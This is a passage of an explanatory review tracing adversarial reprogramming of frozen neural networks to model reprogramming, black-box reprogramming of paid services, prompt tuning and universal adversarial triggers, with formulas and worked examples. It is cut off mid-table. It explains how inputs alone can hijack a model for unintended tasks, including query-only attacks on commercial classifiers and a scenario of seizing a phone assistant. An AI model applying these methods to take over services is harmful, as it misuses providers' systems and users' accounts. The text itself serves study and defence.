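# From adversarial reprogramming to prompt tuning and visual prompting

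## How an input can give a frozen network a new task

Adversarial reprogramming changes only the input to a trained neural network to make it perform a task its owner never chose. Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, introduced it in 2018 in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They learned a single pattern of pixels and added it to every input. With the pattern added, networks that normally name the objects in photographs instead read handwritten digits and counted squares.

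Elsayed and colleagues presented this as an attack. Within a few years, learning an input without changing the model was also a routine way to adapt models for legitimate uses, under the names model reprogramming, soft prompts (for language models) and visual prompts (for image models). Some of these methods grew out of the attack, while others developed separately. They all rely on the idea that part of an input can determine how a network processes the rest, and the attack is the simplest example of this.

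### Weights, gradients and adversarial examples

A neural network processes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For an image, the first inputs are the brightness values of each pixel in red, green and blue. A classifier is a network whose last layer produces one score per label, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The classifiers in the 2018 experiments were trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection.

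Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how much the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. A training program shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times.

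Anyone who has a network can hold its weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how the loss would change if a given pixel were slightly brighter. Attackers use it to make adversarial examples. To make a network mistake a cat for a computer, for instance, an attacker uses the gradient to adjust the image's pixels, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. A single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, can cause errors on most images to which an attacker adds it. Before 2018, these attacks either lowered a model's accuracy or forced an output that the attacker had chosen in advance.

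Transfer learning uses what a model learned on one task to help with another. Developers commonly do this by fine-tuning, which means training some or all of a trained network's weights further on examples of the new task. Reprogramming has the same aim but uses the methods behind adversarial examples. It keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find changes to the input that make the model perform the new task.

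### The attack step by step

Suppose an attacker wants an ImageNet classifier to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel grey images. The classifier, Inception V3, expects 299×299-pixel colour images. The attacker has a copy of the weights and can therefore compute gradients through the network, which is called white-box access.

The attacker first places the digit in the middle of a 299 × 299 image whose other pixels are all zero, and copies it across the three colour channels. Call the result D. Around the digit goes the adversarial program P, which Elsayed and colleagues defined as

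P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for every pixel and colour channel. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values that these networks accept. Since tanh(0) = 0, the program P is zero over the digit, so the sum D + P is the unchanged digit inside a coloured frame.

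The full image has 299² = 89,401 pixels, and the digit covers 28² = 784 of them, less than one per cent. The frame fills the rest. It has 3 × (299² − 28²) = 265,851 trainable values, three per pixel, and the same frame surrounds every digit.

The network can still output only ImageNet labels, so the attacker needs a fixed assignment from old labels to new ones, which can be arbitrary. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) follows the 2018 convention of using the first ten ImageNet labels in order, so "tench" stands for 0, "goldfish" for 1, and so on up to "ostrich" for 9. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) presents a theory of the technique in which the added input, or program, determines which of the frozen classifier's labels an example reaches, and the assignment then converts that label to a new one.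 If a program sends both threes and eights to "tiger shark", no assignment can separate them.

What remains is to find W. Write y for the true digit and h(y) for the ImageNet label that stands for it. The attacker minimises, over W alone and averaged over the training digits,

−log p(h(y) | D + P) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with the fish or bird as the correct answer. The second discourages large values in W, and λ sets how strongly. The target label for a handwritten 4, for example, is "hammerhead". If the network gives that label a probability of 0.001, the classification loss for this digit is about 6.9. Once the program has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

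The attacker computes the gradient for each entry of W by multiplying the gradient for the matching pixel by M(1 − P²). M is zero under the digit, so the classification loss has no influence there. When a pixel of the program is close to −1 or 1, the factor 1 − P² is close to zero and the pixel hardly changes. Each digit produces a different gradient for the frame, and each update uses the average over a batch. For Inception V3 and MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues made 60,000 updates with 400 digits each, or 400 passes through the 60,000 training images.

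The attacker does all that work before the attack. To classify a new digit, the attacker then adds it to the finished frame, submits the picture, and looks up the network's output in a list of ten labels, where "hammerhead" means 4. The main difference from earlier adversarial examples is that the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer for the new digit or compute a new perturbation for it, because the network does the classifying.

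### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Because the program is identical for every digit, it can only push all of a linear model's answers in one direction. Elsayed and colleagues made this argument in general form, but a model with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose a model takes a data value x and a program value p, computes the score 2x + 3p, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. With p = 0, the input x = 1 scores 2 and x = −1 scores −2, so the answers are yes and no. An attacker who wants to swap the answers can try p = 1, which gives scores of 5 and 1, both yes, or p = −1, which gives −1 and −5, both no. No value of p will work, because 3p is added to both scores and the score for x = 1 stays exactly 4 higher. The program can bias the model towards one answer, but it can't change the weight that multiplies x. The same is true of a linear model with a thousand labels,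 where the program adds to each label's score a constant that doesn't depend on the digit.

A single nonlinearity in the model is enough to change this. Suppose two ReLU units compute max(0, x + p) and max(0, −x − p), and the model answers yes when their sum, the score, is above 2. With p = 2, the input x = 1 scores 3 (yes) and x = −1 scores 1 (no). With p = −2, the scores are 1 and 3, so the answers swap. The program does this by changing which unit is switched off. The second unit outputs zero for both inputs at p = 2, and the first does at p = −2.

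Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that the same mechanism works at scale. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights. The new task has two classes, each a noisy version of one of two opposite patterns of plus and minus values. They sort the hidden units into "helpful" ones, which push the score towards the right class, and "unhelpful" ones, which push it the other way. Then they solve a set of linear equations for an input p that adds nothing to the sums in the helpful units and a large negative number to the sum in every unhelpful one. The equations have a solution because there are no more hidden units than input dimensions. As the input dimension grows, the expected accuracy approaches 100%, provided the width of the layer and the scale and noise of the data stay within certain limits.

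An added input acts on the first layer just as a change of biases would, as Elsayed and colleagues pointed out. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently wide network with fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region through the choice of its hidden units' biases alone. In their experiments, one random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven ten-class image tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. On most of the tasks, it did about as well as a network of the same size in which they trained all 25 million or so parameters.

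A picture frame has less power than that, because it cannot set each bias separately. The widths in the proof are also enormous, as Williams and colleagues say. The ImageNet networks in the 2018 attack are convolutional, so each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of the image. Units over the middle of the digit receive nothing from the frame, and the frame and the digit first interact some layers further in. The theory shows that a constant input can in principle redirect a nonlinear network, but experiments are needed to find out how well a particular frame redirects a particular network.

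### What the 2018 experiments found

Elsayed and colleagues tried the attack on six ImageNet classifiers, three from the Inception family and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Each of the three main tasks had ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

In the simplest task, the network had to count the white squares, from one to ten, in a small image. The reprogrammed classifiers were right 98 to 100% of the time. They scored 95 to 98% on MNIST test digits and 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 scores are far above chance but well short of what a network trained for that task achieves. The researchers could not tell whether this shortfall arose because the program cannot express what the task needs or because the optimisation failed to find a good program that exists.

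Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the program achieves high accuracy on MNIST digits merely by connecting an ImageNet network's existing stroke and edge detectors to new labels. They shuffled the digits' pixels, which removes recognisable shapes but leaves a pattern that can still be classified. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, so the new images need not resemble photographs or contain recognisable shapes. The program may still reuse something the network learned, but that is very unlikely to be a stroke detector.

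A second control used a network that had undergone adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples. For each training image, the developer searches for the small perturbation that raises the loss most, then trains the network to lower the loss on the perturbed image instead of the clean one. If reprogramming exploited the same weakness as adversarial examples, this defence should have hindered it. But an adversarially trained Inception V3 reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST after reprogramming, as good as the undefended network.

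That control holds for MNIST but not for harder tasks. In *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reprogrammed two versions of a newer image network, XCiT-S12, with a learned frame and a random assignment of labels, much as in the original attack. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained version reached 68% and the adversarially trained one 36%. On a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, they reached 44% and 10%. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much harder to reprogram, but it does not prevent reprogramming, since the attacker still does well above chance on CIFAR-10.

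### Does the network need to have learned anything?

The control that attracted the most later work used untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues gave the six architectures random weights and tried to reprogram them for MNIST. Five reached test accuracies of only 10% to 45%. The researchers inferred that the network's original task matters and that the program repurposes features learned in training. But the 50-layer ResNet reached 93% with random weights, which does not fit that explanation well. The researchers also suggested that the low accuracies might simply have come from random weights with the wrong scale.

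Englert and Lazić followed up that alternative and found a good deal in it. All the networks they used contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them with the help of averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages. In the software they used, the default values make these layers do nothing, so that the numbers can drift to unhelpful sizes on their way through many layers. The remedy was cheap. They passed one batch of 50 images of pure random noise through each network, let the normalisation layers record their averages, and froze everything. Then they trained adversarial programs in the usual way. Four of their six architectures have a direct counterpart in the 2018 experiment:

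| Untrained network | MNIST accuracy, 2018 | MNIST accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45% | 90% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 93% | 89% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 18% | 91% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 10% | 72% |

The two columns differ in how the digit is combined with the program, as well as in the normalisation. For the 2022 figures, Englert and Lazić enlarged the digit to the full size of the image and blended it with the program, at a weight of about 5% for the digit and 95% for the program. They also tried the original frame, which gave lower and less reliable accuracy. Even so, the old conclusion does not hold for MNIST, because an untrained network can be reprogrammed to read digits if its internal numbers have a sensible scale. They tested only MNIST and two similar sets of small grey images, so whether this extends to harder tasks is an open question.

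Training can also make a network harder to reprogram. In the same paper, Englert and Lazić proved that training a two-layer network for long enough on data where any single example is enough to separate the classes leaves every hidden unit either at zero or pointing in one of two directions. A program works by selecting among hidden units, so this leaves almost nothing to select from. For a large family of new tasks, no program then does better than guessing when the input dimension is large.

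Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in experiments on fourteen combinations of network, original task and new task. Networks trained on ImageNet reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST digits and 97 to 98% on handwritten Chinese numerals. Networks trained on the Chinese numerals reached only 19 to 22% on MNIST, so similarity between the old and new tasks evidently did not help. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on a small, simple dataset computes a simple function, even if the network is large, and that a program can do little with a simple function. This agrees with the theorem about tidy data.

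Their mathematical account is less convincing. They treat the loss as approximately linear and show that the best program then lowers it by the size of the average input gradient. Reprogramming should therefore succeed when the gradients for different examples point in similar directions, a property they call gradient alignment. Alignment had a 0.98 correlation with accuracy when measured after the program was trained, but no significant correlation when measured beforehand. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success.

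The linear argument from 2018 may explain why the early measurement fails. When a network wrongly gives many examples the same label, a program can lower the average loss by moving them all away from that label. The gradients for this shift are well aligned, but the shift doesn't help separate one digit from another. This fits the two networks trained on Chinese numerals. Before optimisation, they put nearly all MNIST digits under one or a few labels. Their alignment was above 90%, by far the highest of the fourteen cases, yet reprogramming failed on both.

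### The harms and benefits the authors foresaw

Elsayed and colleagues showed that the attack can be less conspicuous than a digit in a frame of coloured noise. It still worked after they made the program smaller, limited how strong its pixels could be, and finally hid both the program and the new task's image inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph. But shrinking the program reduces accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues cut the width of the area available to the program from the full 224 pixels to 64, one ImageNet network's accuracy on MNIST dropped from 91% to 71%. An automatic check may still detect a program that people don't notice.

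The most direct harm Elsayed and colleagues foresaw was theft of computing power. An attacker might reprogram the classifier behind a cloud photo service to solve captchas, the image puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and so use the provider's computers to open spam accounts. An attacker could do more with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, because some of them can in principle carry out any computation. With inputs for a few elementary operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, the attacker could chain those operations to do arbitrary work like mining cryptocurrency. Elsayed and colleagues thought it worse still that someone might use a system for a task that violates its provider's code of ethics. They also imagined an image or sound file that takes over the digital assistant on a person's phone, along with its access to email, calendar, social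 media accounts and credit cards.

The experiments did not test most of these threats. They covered only image classifiers, and the attacker had the weights. Someone with a classifier's weights can already run or fine-tune it without an adversarial program. Stealing computation makes sense only when the victim pays to run a model that the attacker also has a copy of, or when the attacker can learn a program from the model's outputs alone, which the 2018 attack did not attempt. The forbidden task and the captured assistant were the more serious worries, but the paper supported them only with an analogy.

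In the same discussion, Elsayed and colleagues described reprogramming as a new form of transfer learning that modifies the input instead of replacing the last layer, the usual practice. They hoped it would make systems easier to repurpose and cheaper to run, because several tasks could share a single network. This hope has lasted longer than the captcha scenario. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) still uses the formula P = tanh(W ⊙ M) and calls P an "adversarial program", although its purpose is to adapt a model to its user's own task.

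## Reprogramming as a way to reuse models

Adversarial reprogramming needed very little change to become a way of reusing models. Elsayed and colleagues had already described the attack in general terms, as converting a new input into something the network accepts, running the network, and converting its output into an answer. They noted that any consistent conversion would work for both the input and the output, and that several ImageNet labels could represent one answer. They considered reprogramming much harder than ordinary transfer learning because an attacker cannot change the model.

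Between 2018 and 2020, the purpose of reprogramming changed while the optimisation stayed the same. In 2018 the purpose was to let an attacker get work out of someone else's network. Elsayed and colleagues likened it to parasitic computing, in which one party exploits a communication protocol to make other people's machines do its calculations. By 2020 the purpose was to help people with too little data to train a network of their own, and the user was a researcher with a public model or a paying customer of a prediction service. The early work only had to show that a photo classifier could count squares at all, but as a method of transfer learning, reprogramming has to compete with fine-tuning on accuracy and cost.

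### The three parts of a reprogrammed model

Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, a survey of the field, gave the general method its usual description. A reprogrammed model is a composition of three functions,

h ∘ f ∘ g

which means that the answer for a new example x is h(f(g(x))). The input transformation g turns x into something the frozen model f accepts, and the output mapping h translates the output of f into an answer. In the digit attack, g places the digit inside the learned frame, f is Inception V3, and h turns "hammerhead" into 4. All the learning takes place in g and sometimes h.

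Chen requires the new task to have inputs no larger than the old task's and no more classes, because reprogramming goes from a richer task to a simpler one. An ImageNet network, with its large images and 1,000 labels, can therefore accommodate many new tasks. Users can often meet the size condition by shrinking their data, though this loses detail. The condition on classes follows from the simplest kind of h, which assigns each old label to one new label and so cannot produce more new labels than there are old ones.

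Chen also allows h to be a linear layer with trained weights, which need not obey that limit, but this makes the results harder to interpret. The usual way to adapt a model with little compute is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's internal features, which needs no learned input. If h has trained weights and takes those same features as input, the combination includes a linear probe as a special case. Good accuracy is then little evidence that the learned input helps, unless it is compared with the accuracy of the probe alone.

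### Learning a program from a model's answers

*Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) was the turning point because its method needs no access to the model's weights. Tsai, Chen and Ho kept the formula P = tanh(W ⊙ M) but assumed that the user could only send inputs to the model and read its scores, which is called black-box access. This access provides no gradients, so they estimated the gradient from the scores, a technique known as zeroth-order optimisation.

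The idea is to nudge all the values in W at once, in a random direction, and see how much the loss changes. Let U be a random direction of length 1, β a small step, L the loss and d the number of values in W. One nudge gives the estimate

d · [L(W + βU) − L(W)] / β · U

The fraction is the slope of the loss along U. Suppose W has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 0). Along U = (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 1.8 and the estimate is 2 × 1.8 × U = (2.16, 2.88). Along U = (0.8, −0.6), the slope is 2.4 and the estimate is (3.84, −2.88). Both estimates are far off, but their average is the true gradient, because two directions at right angles cover the whole plane.

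A real program has far too many directions to try them all. A frame around a 200 × 200 picture in a 299 × 299 colour image has 148,203 values, and for a picture of that size Tsai and colleagues averaged 25 nudges per update. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors tend to cancel over many updates. Every training image in a batch needs one query without a nudge and one for each nudge, so a batch of 20 images with 25 nudges takes 520 queries.

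They also changed the output mapping so that several ImageNet labels stood for each answer, and the answer's score was the average of their probabilities. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead stand for "autism", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the score for autism is 0.2. To choose the labels, they first ran the new data through the network without a program and gave each class the labels that the network assigned to it most often. This raised accuracy by about three to five points over a random choice. A loss function that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right raised accuracy by a similar amount, at least when the gradients were estimates.

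The main test had nothing to do with photographs. It used brain scans of 503 people with autism and 531 without. Each scan became a 200 × 200 grid whose entries record how strongly the activity of two brain regions is correlated. Two further tasks used medical photographs: grading diabetic eye disease, and sorting skin lesions into seven types. With ResNet 50 as the frozen model, the accuracies were:

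| New task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed with true gradients | Reprogrammed from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, 2 classes | 51.6% | 52.9% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | 73.4% | 76.6% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 72.1% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 81.7% |

Reprogramming without gradients lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 points, which is the paper's most solid result. The wide lead over fine-tuning on autism is less convincing. The fine-tuned network barely beat chance, but a published method designed for these scans reached 69.4%, so the scans evidently held usable information that this fine-tuning recipe missed. Reprogramming from queries performed about as well as the specialised method, given that an accuracy near 70% on 1,034 people has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On eye disease, the best published single network, a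 ResNet 50 fine-tuned with carefully designed data augmentation, scored 81.4%, slightly above both versions of reprogramming. Reprogramming was therefore a serious competitor on small medical datasets, but Chen's broader claim that it beats transfer learning in many applications depends a good deal on how well the transfer learning was done.

### Commercial services for about $20

Tsai and colleagues then tried the method on models that they could not inspect. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered one service that separated safe images from unsafe ones and another that looked for gore, drugs and two grades of nudity, with "safe" as a fifth label. Microsoft's Custom Vision trains a classifier on whatever labelled images a customer uploads, and the researchers had it train one on 43 kinds of traffic sign. These are the results with the most nudges per update that they tried:

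| Service | New task | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, safe or unsafe | Autism | 24,000 | 65.7% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 23,800 | 67.3% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Diabetic eye disease | 26,400 | 72.8% | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | 67.8% | $20.46 |

(For the Microsoft model the paper's text gives 69.15%, which disagrees with its own table.)

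Two of these cases are exactly at Chen's limit on classes, one with two labels for two answers and the other with five for five. The Microsoft case gives the clearest evidence that the learned frame was responsible for the accuracy. Accuracy was 48% with one nudge per update, which is no better than chance, but rose to 62% with five and 68% with ten. The number of queries at each setting matches a single pass through the 930 training scans (930 × 11 = 10,230 for ten nudges), so the gain came from better gradient estimates rather than longer training. The eye-disease figure is harder to judge because Tsai and colleagues do not report how common each grade is, and always guessing the most common grade might score well too.

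Chen later put the bill at about 20 dollars. That is roughly right for training each autism program, but it excludes the further query that each diagnosis requires. The Microsoft case was also more a demonstration than a saving, since a customer who wanted an autism classifier could have uploaded the brain scans directly to Custom Vision. The owner of a moderation service might regard such use as hijacking, whether or not it works.

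Later attempts cost far more. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* applied the 2020 method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on ten image datasets. Average accuracy rose from 57.2% without any program to 61.4%, while a program trained with true gradients reached 74.4%. The query-only method needed 613 million calls, which would have cost over $1.2 million at the two dollars per thousand that Microsoft charged in 2020. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable commercial model than those of 2020, a newer query-only method called BlackVIP gained only 0.7 points. The researchers think this is because GPT-4o largely ignores small disturbances to an image, so slightly changing the pixels gives almost no information about how to improve the program.

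An alternative is to send each training image to the service once, train a linear layer on top of a public image model to imitate the service's answers, and then learn a program for this local model with exact gradients. On GPT-4o's task the gain was 27.8 points, and on the ten datasets the average was 65.4% with about 20,000 calls. But the finished system doesn't use the service, so this method reprograms a local model that has learned from the service. The system also inherits the local model's weaknesses. On a dataset of car models it scored 43.2%, while CLIP with no adaptation scored 65.2%.

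### What more data can and cannot repair

None of these experiments shows in advance whether a disappointing program needs more training examples or a different design. Ye, Chen and Liu's theory of reprogramming addresses this by dividing a reprogrammed classifier's avoidable error into an estimation error, which shrinks as examples are added, and an approximation error, which does not. They consider a frozen model that returns only its top label.

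Suppose a model can answer only "cat", "dog" or "car", and someone wants it to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. Four kinds of leaf are equally common, and two programs are available:

| Leaf | Correct answer | Label under program A | Label under program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Healthy | cat | cat |
| Old | Healthy | dog | car |
| Rusted | Diseased | dog | dog |
| Mildewed | Diseased | car | dog |

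With program A, the model labels both old healthy leaves and rusted leaves "dog". Whatever meaning the output mapping assigns to "dog", it will misclassify one of the two kinds, and so at least 25% of all leaves. Even a million labelled leaves would not help, because the output mapping receives the same label for both kinds. Ye, Chen and Liu call this source-label information loss, and the remedy is a better input transformation.

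With Program B, healthy and diseased leaves never get the same label, so there are no errors if "cat" and "car" both mean healthy and "dog" means diseased. But if each answer can have only one label, as in the original digit attack, either "cat" or "car" has no meaning, and a quarter of the leaves are wrong again. These errors come from the restricted output mapping rather than the program, and the many-to-one mapping of 2020 fixes them.

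More data helps a learner choose among the available options. If a training set happens to contain no old leaves, program A with "cat" as healthy and the other two labels as diseased makes no mistakes on it, and neither does program B. The learner then has no basis for preferring B, and if it chooses A, it will misjudge every old leaf. With 20 random leaves, the chance that none are old is only about 0.3%.

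Ye, Chen and Liu prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimation error of the best-fitting combination is at most

4√6 · √[(log R + log H + log(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples. R is the largest number of different label patterns that the available programs can produce on 2n examples, and H is the largest number of ways in which the output mapping can rename one such pattern. The two counts enter as a sum of logarithms, so freedom in the program and freedom in the renaming both cost data. For one family of two-class tasks they also prove that no learning method can avoid either cost.

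The bound is extremely loose as a practical guide to sample size. In the leaf example, R is at most 2 and H at most 8, but guaranteeing an estimation error below ten points with 95% confidence would take about 55,000 leaves. For programs that add a pattern to the input, the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the number of trainable values. The autism program had about 148,000 values and about 930 training scans, so the bound gives no guarantee there. The bound identifies the sources of error but does not explain why reprogramming did so well on so little data.

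An experiment with handwritten digits shows both kinds of error. Ye, Chen and Liu took networks trained on upright digits and used only their predicted digits to classify images rotated by 90 degrees as odd or even. When the input transformation could rotate the image and the output mapping could label any predicted digit odd or even, the error with one type of network was about 1% after 50 examples. Without rotation, it was 44% after 50 examples and 40% after 3,200. When rotation was allowed but the mapping could only split the digits at a threshold, such as 0–4 against 5–9, the error fell from 40% to 36% and stayed there.

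An untrained network with the full choice of rotations and mappings remained near chance. Ye, Chen and Liu take this to confirm that reprogramming helps only if the frozen model already separates what the new task needs to separate. But Englert and Lazić did reprogram untrained networks to classify digits, using an image-sized set of learned pixels. Four rotations are a very small set of programs, so the control shows only that this set cannot make an untrained network perform the task.

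Other theoretical work focuses on the frozen model instead of the parts around it. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) links success to the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, a table of how similarly a network treats each pair of examples. When that eigenvalue is close to zero, the network hardly distinguishes some combinations of examples. The paper argues that the smallest eigenvalues for the old and new tasks are proportional, given some additional assumptions, including that the frozen model belongs to a mathematically convenient class of functions. Such results could help someone choose a model to reprogram, whereas the 2026 analysis helps with designing g and h once the model is fixed.

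### One scheme for reprogramming and prompting

By 2025, people were adapting models through their inputs under so many names that the same term could mean different things. "Prompt tuning", for instance, sometimes meant rewording a text and sometimes meant learning vectors that correspond to no words. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey with Chen among its authors, proposed a single scheme for all of it. They describe each method by four choices:

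- **Format:** whether a person fixes the added information or an optimiser learns it.
- **Location:** whether it enters at the raw input, at the embeddings (the vectors of numbers by which a language model represents words or pieces of words), or at the hidden activations deeper inside.
- **Operator:** whether the method adds it to the data, places it alongside, or passes the data through a function.
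- **Output alignment:** how the model's output becomes an answer.

The digit attack is learned, enters at the raw input, uses addition and needs a label mapping. In-context prompting, where a user shows a language model a few solved examples before the question, is fixed, enters at the raw input, uses placement alongside and often needs no alignment. The survey sorts the three main families like this:

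| | Model reprogramming | Prompt tuning | In-context prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Learned | Learned | Fixed |
| Location | Raw input or embeddings | Embeddings or hidden activations | Raw input |
| Operator | Any of the three | Alongside, or a function | Any of the three |
| Output alignment | Label mapping or linear layer | Linear layer, parsing rule or none | Parsing rule or none |

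Location is the most useful of the four because it determines what access a person needs. Anyone who can query a model can change its raw input, but changing embeddings or hidden activations requires some access to the model's internals. The difference in the last row arises because a classifier can only choose from its old labels, which somebody has to map to the new task's labels, while a language model can often write the answer in the form the user wants.

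As a definition, though, the scheme excludes very little. Ye, Cai and colleagues offer it as a "complete vocabulary" for every method that works through a model's interfaces, the places where someone can feed in information. Even asking a chatbot for the capital of Peru fits, as a case with fixed text, raw input and no alignment. The definition does require a task outside the model's original training task, but a language model's original task is to predict the next piece of text, so either every question counts as outside it or none does. The survey also includes retrieval, which adds documents to a prompt, and adapters, which are small trained layers inserted into a network. Adapters leave the old weights alone but add new ones, which makes it hard to distinguish even between changing the input and changing the model.

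The scheme's explanation is weaker than its terminology. Ye, Cai and colleagues attribute all three families to a model's "interface sensitivity", the same tendency to react strongly to small input changes that makes adversarial examples possible. In their formula, this sensitivity is negligible below some threshold of model size and then grows with the logarithm of size, but they give no procedure for measuring it and no values for the constants. GPT-4o is hard to describe with a single measure of sensitivity, because it barely responded to learned changes in pixels but readily follows written instructions.

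The evidence Ye, Cai and colleagues give on in-context prompting has a similar problem. Accuracy depends on the order of the examples, which fits their view that a prompt reconfigures the model's computation, but it fits equally well with any other account in which the output depends on the prompt. They list as open questions why and when reprogramming works and how to predict whether a given model will suit a given task. A shared description also doesn't imply a shared origin, and they say the three families largely grew up in separate research communities.

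## Searching for prompt words and word embeddings

An attacker can make small changes to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. The loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding, but a small step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that isn't in the table, so no typed text can produce it.

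Researchers search for prompts in two ways. Some search among real tokens, which produces a hard prompt that anyone can type. Others train embedding vectors that need not match any token, which produces a soft prompt and requires access to the model's embeddings.

### Translating one vocabulary into another

In the year the attack appeared, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) extended it to text in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*. They translated each token of the new text into a token that the frozen classifier knew, rather than surrounding the text with a fixed phrase, the counterpart of the picture frame.

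In one experiment, the classifier sorted English questions into six types, and the new task was to tell which of five origins a surname had. The program replaced letters with words. For the letter at position i, it computed

h_i = θ[0, t_(i+2)] + θ[1, t_(i+1)] + θ[2, t_i] + θ[3, t_(i−1)] + θ[4, t_(i−2)]

where t_i is the letter and each θ[j, t] is a learned list of scores, one for every word in the classifier's vocabulary. The program thus adds up five lists, for the letter itself and two neighbours on each side, turns the total into probabilities and draws a word. "Murphy" became a string that included "world", "live", "city" and "university". The classifier took this for a question about a place, and "place" was the label that stood for Scottish.

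Gradients can't pass through the step that draws a word. An attacker with the weights can get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which gives the classifier a weighted blend of all the words, with some random noise, and gradually lowers a "temperature" setting until the blend is close to a single word. An attacker who only receives labels can use REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. It draws a string of words and submits it, then makes those words more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. REINFORCE needs even less information than the query method of Tsai and colleagues, which needed the model's scores.

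| Original task → new task | Network | With weights | Labels only | Untrained network, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → surnames | Recurrent | 97.0% | 81.0% | 44.3% |
| Questions → surnames | Convolutional | 99.2% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Surnames → questions | Recurrent | 95.2% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Film reviews → Arabic tweets | Convolutional | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

It is hard to tell how much the frozen classifier contributes, because the translation table is itself a sizeable trained model. For surnames it has 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 values. For the film-review classifier it has almost 48 million, learned from 1,600 tweets. To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network with the same five-token window directly on each new task. It reached only 71.5% on surnames and 74.8% on the tweets, less than every attack that used the classifier's weights. But the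 last column of the table weakens their conclusion that the classifier's original training matters. With an untrained convolutional network, the same kind of program came within three points of the trained one on the tweets and within about six on surnames. In those cases, the translation table and almost any nonlinear network would have been enough to reach most of the accuracy. The recurrent networks are better evidence that the original training helps, although poorly scaled random weights could also explain the low accuracies of the untrained ones, as Englert and Lazić later found for images.

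### From attack triggers to AutoPrompt

Finding a prompt that stays the same for every input takes a different kind of search, which came from work on making classifiers fail. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of tokens that make a model give a chosen answer for any text containing them. They described these triggers as universal perturbations adapted to text. For one classifier of film reviews, they found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. They had excluded words that express sentiment because the search could otherwise have simply chosen one of those.

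Their search builds on an earlier attack called HotFlip and uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by approximately

(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. A single gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

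Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used this search in *AutoPrompt* to find helpful prompts. They wanted to know what masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in hidden words, had learned before fine-tuning. To test for sentiment, they put the same few trigger tokens and a blank after every review, then compared how likely the model was to fill the blank with words from a "positive" list or a "negative" one.

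Suppose the review is "a real joy", the correct answer is positive, and one trigger slot currently holds "the". Pretend that embeddings have only two numbers and that the gradient of the log-probability of "positive" at that slot is (2, −1):

| Candidate | Embedding | Embedding · gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
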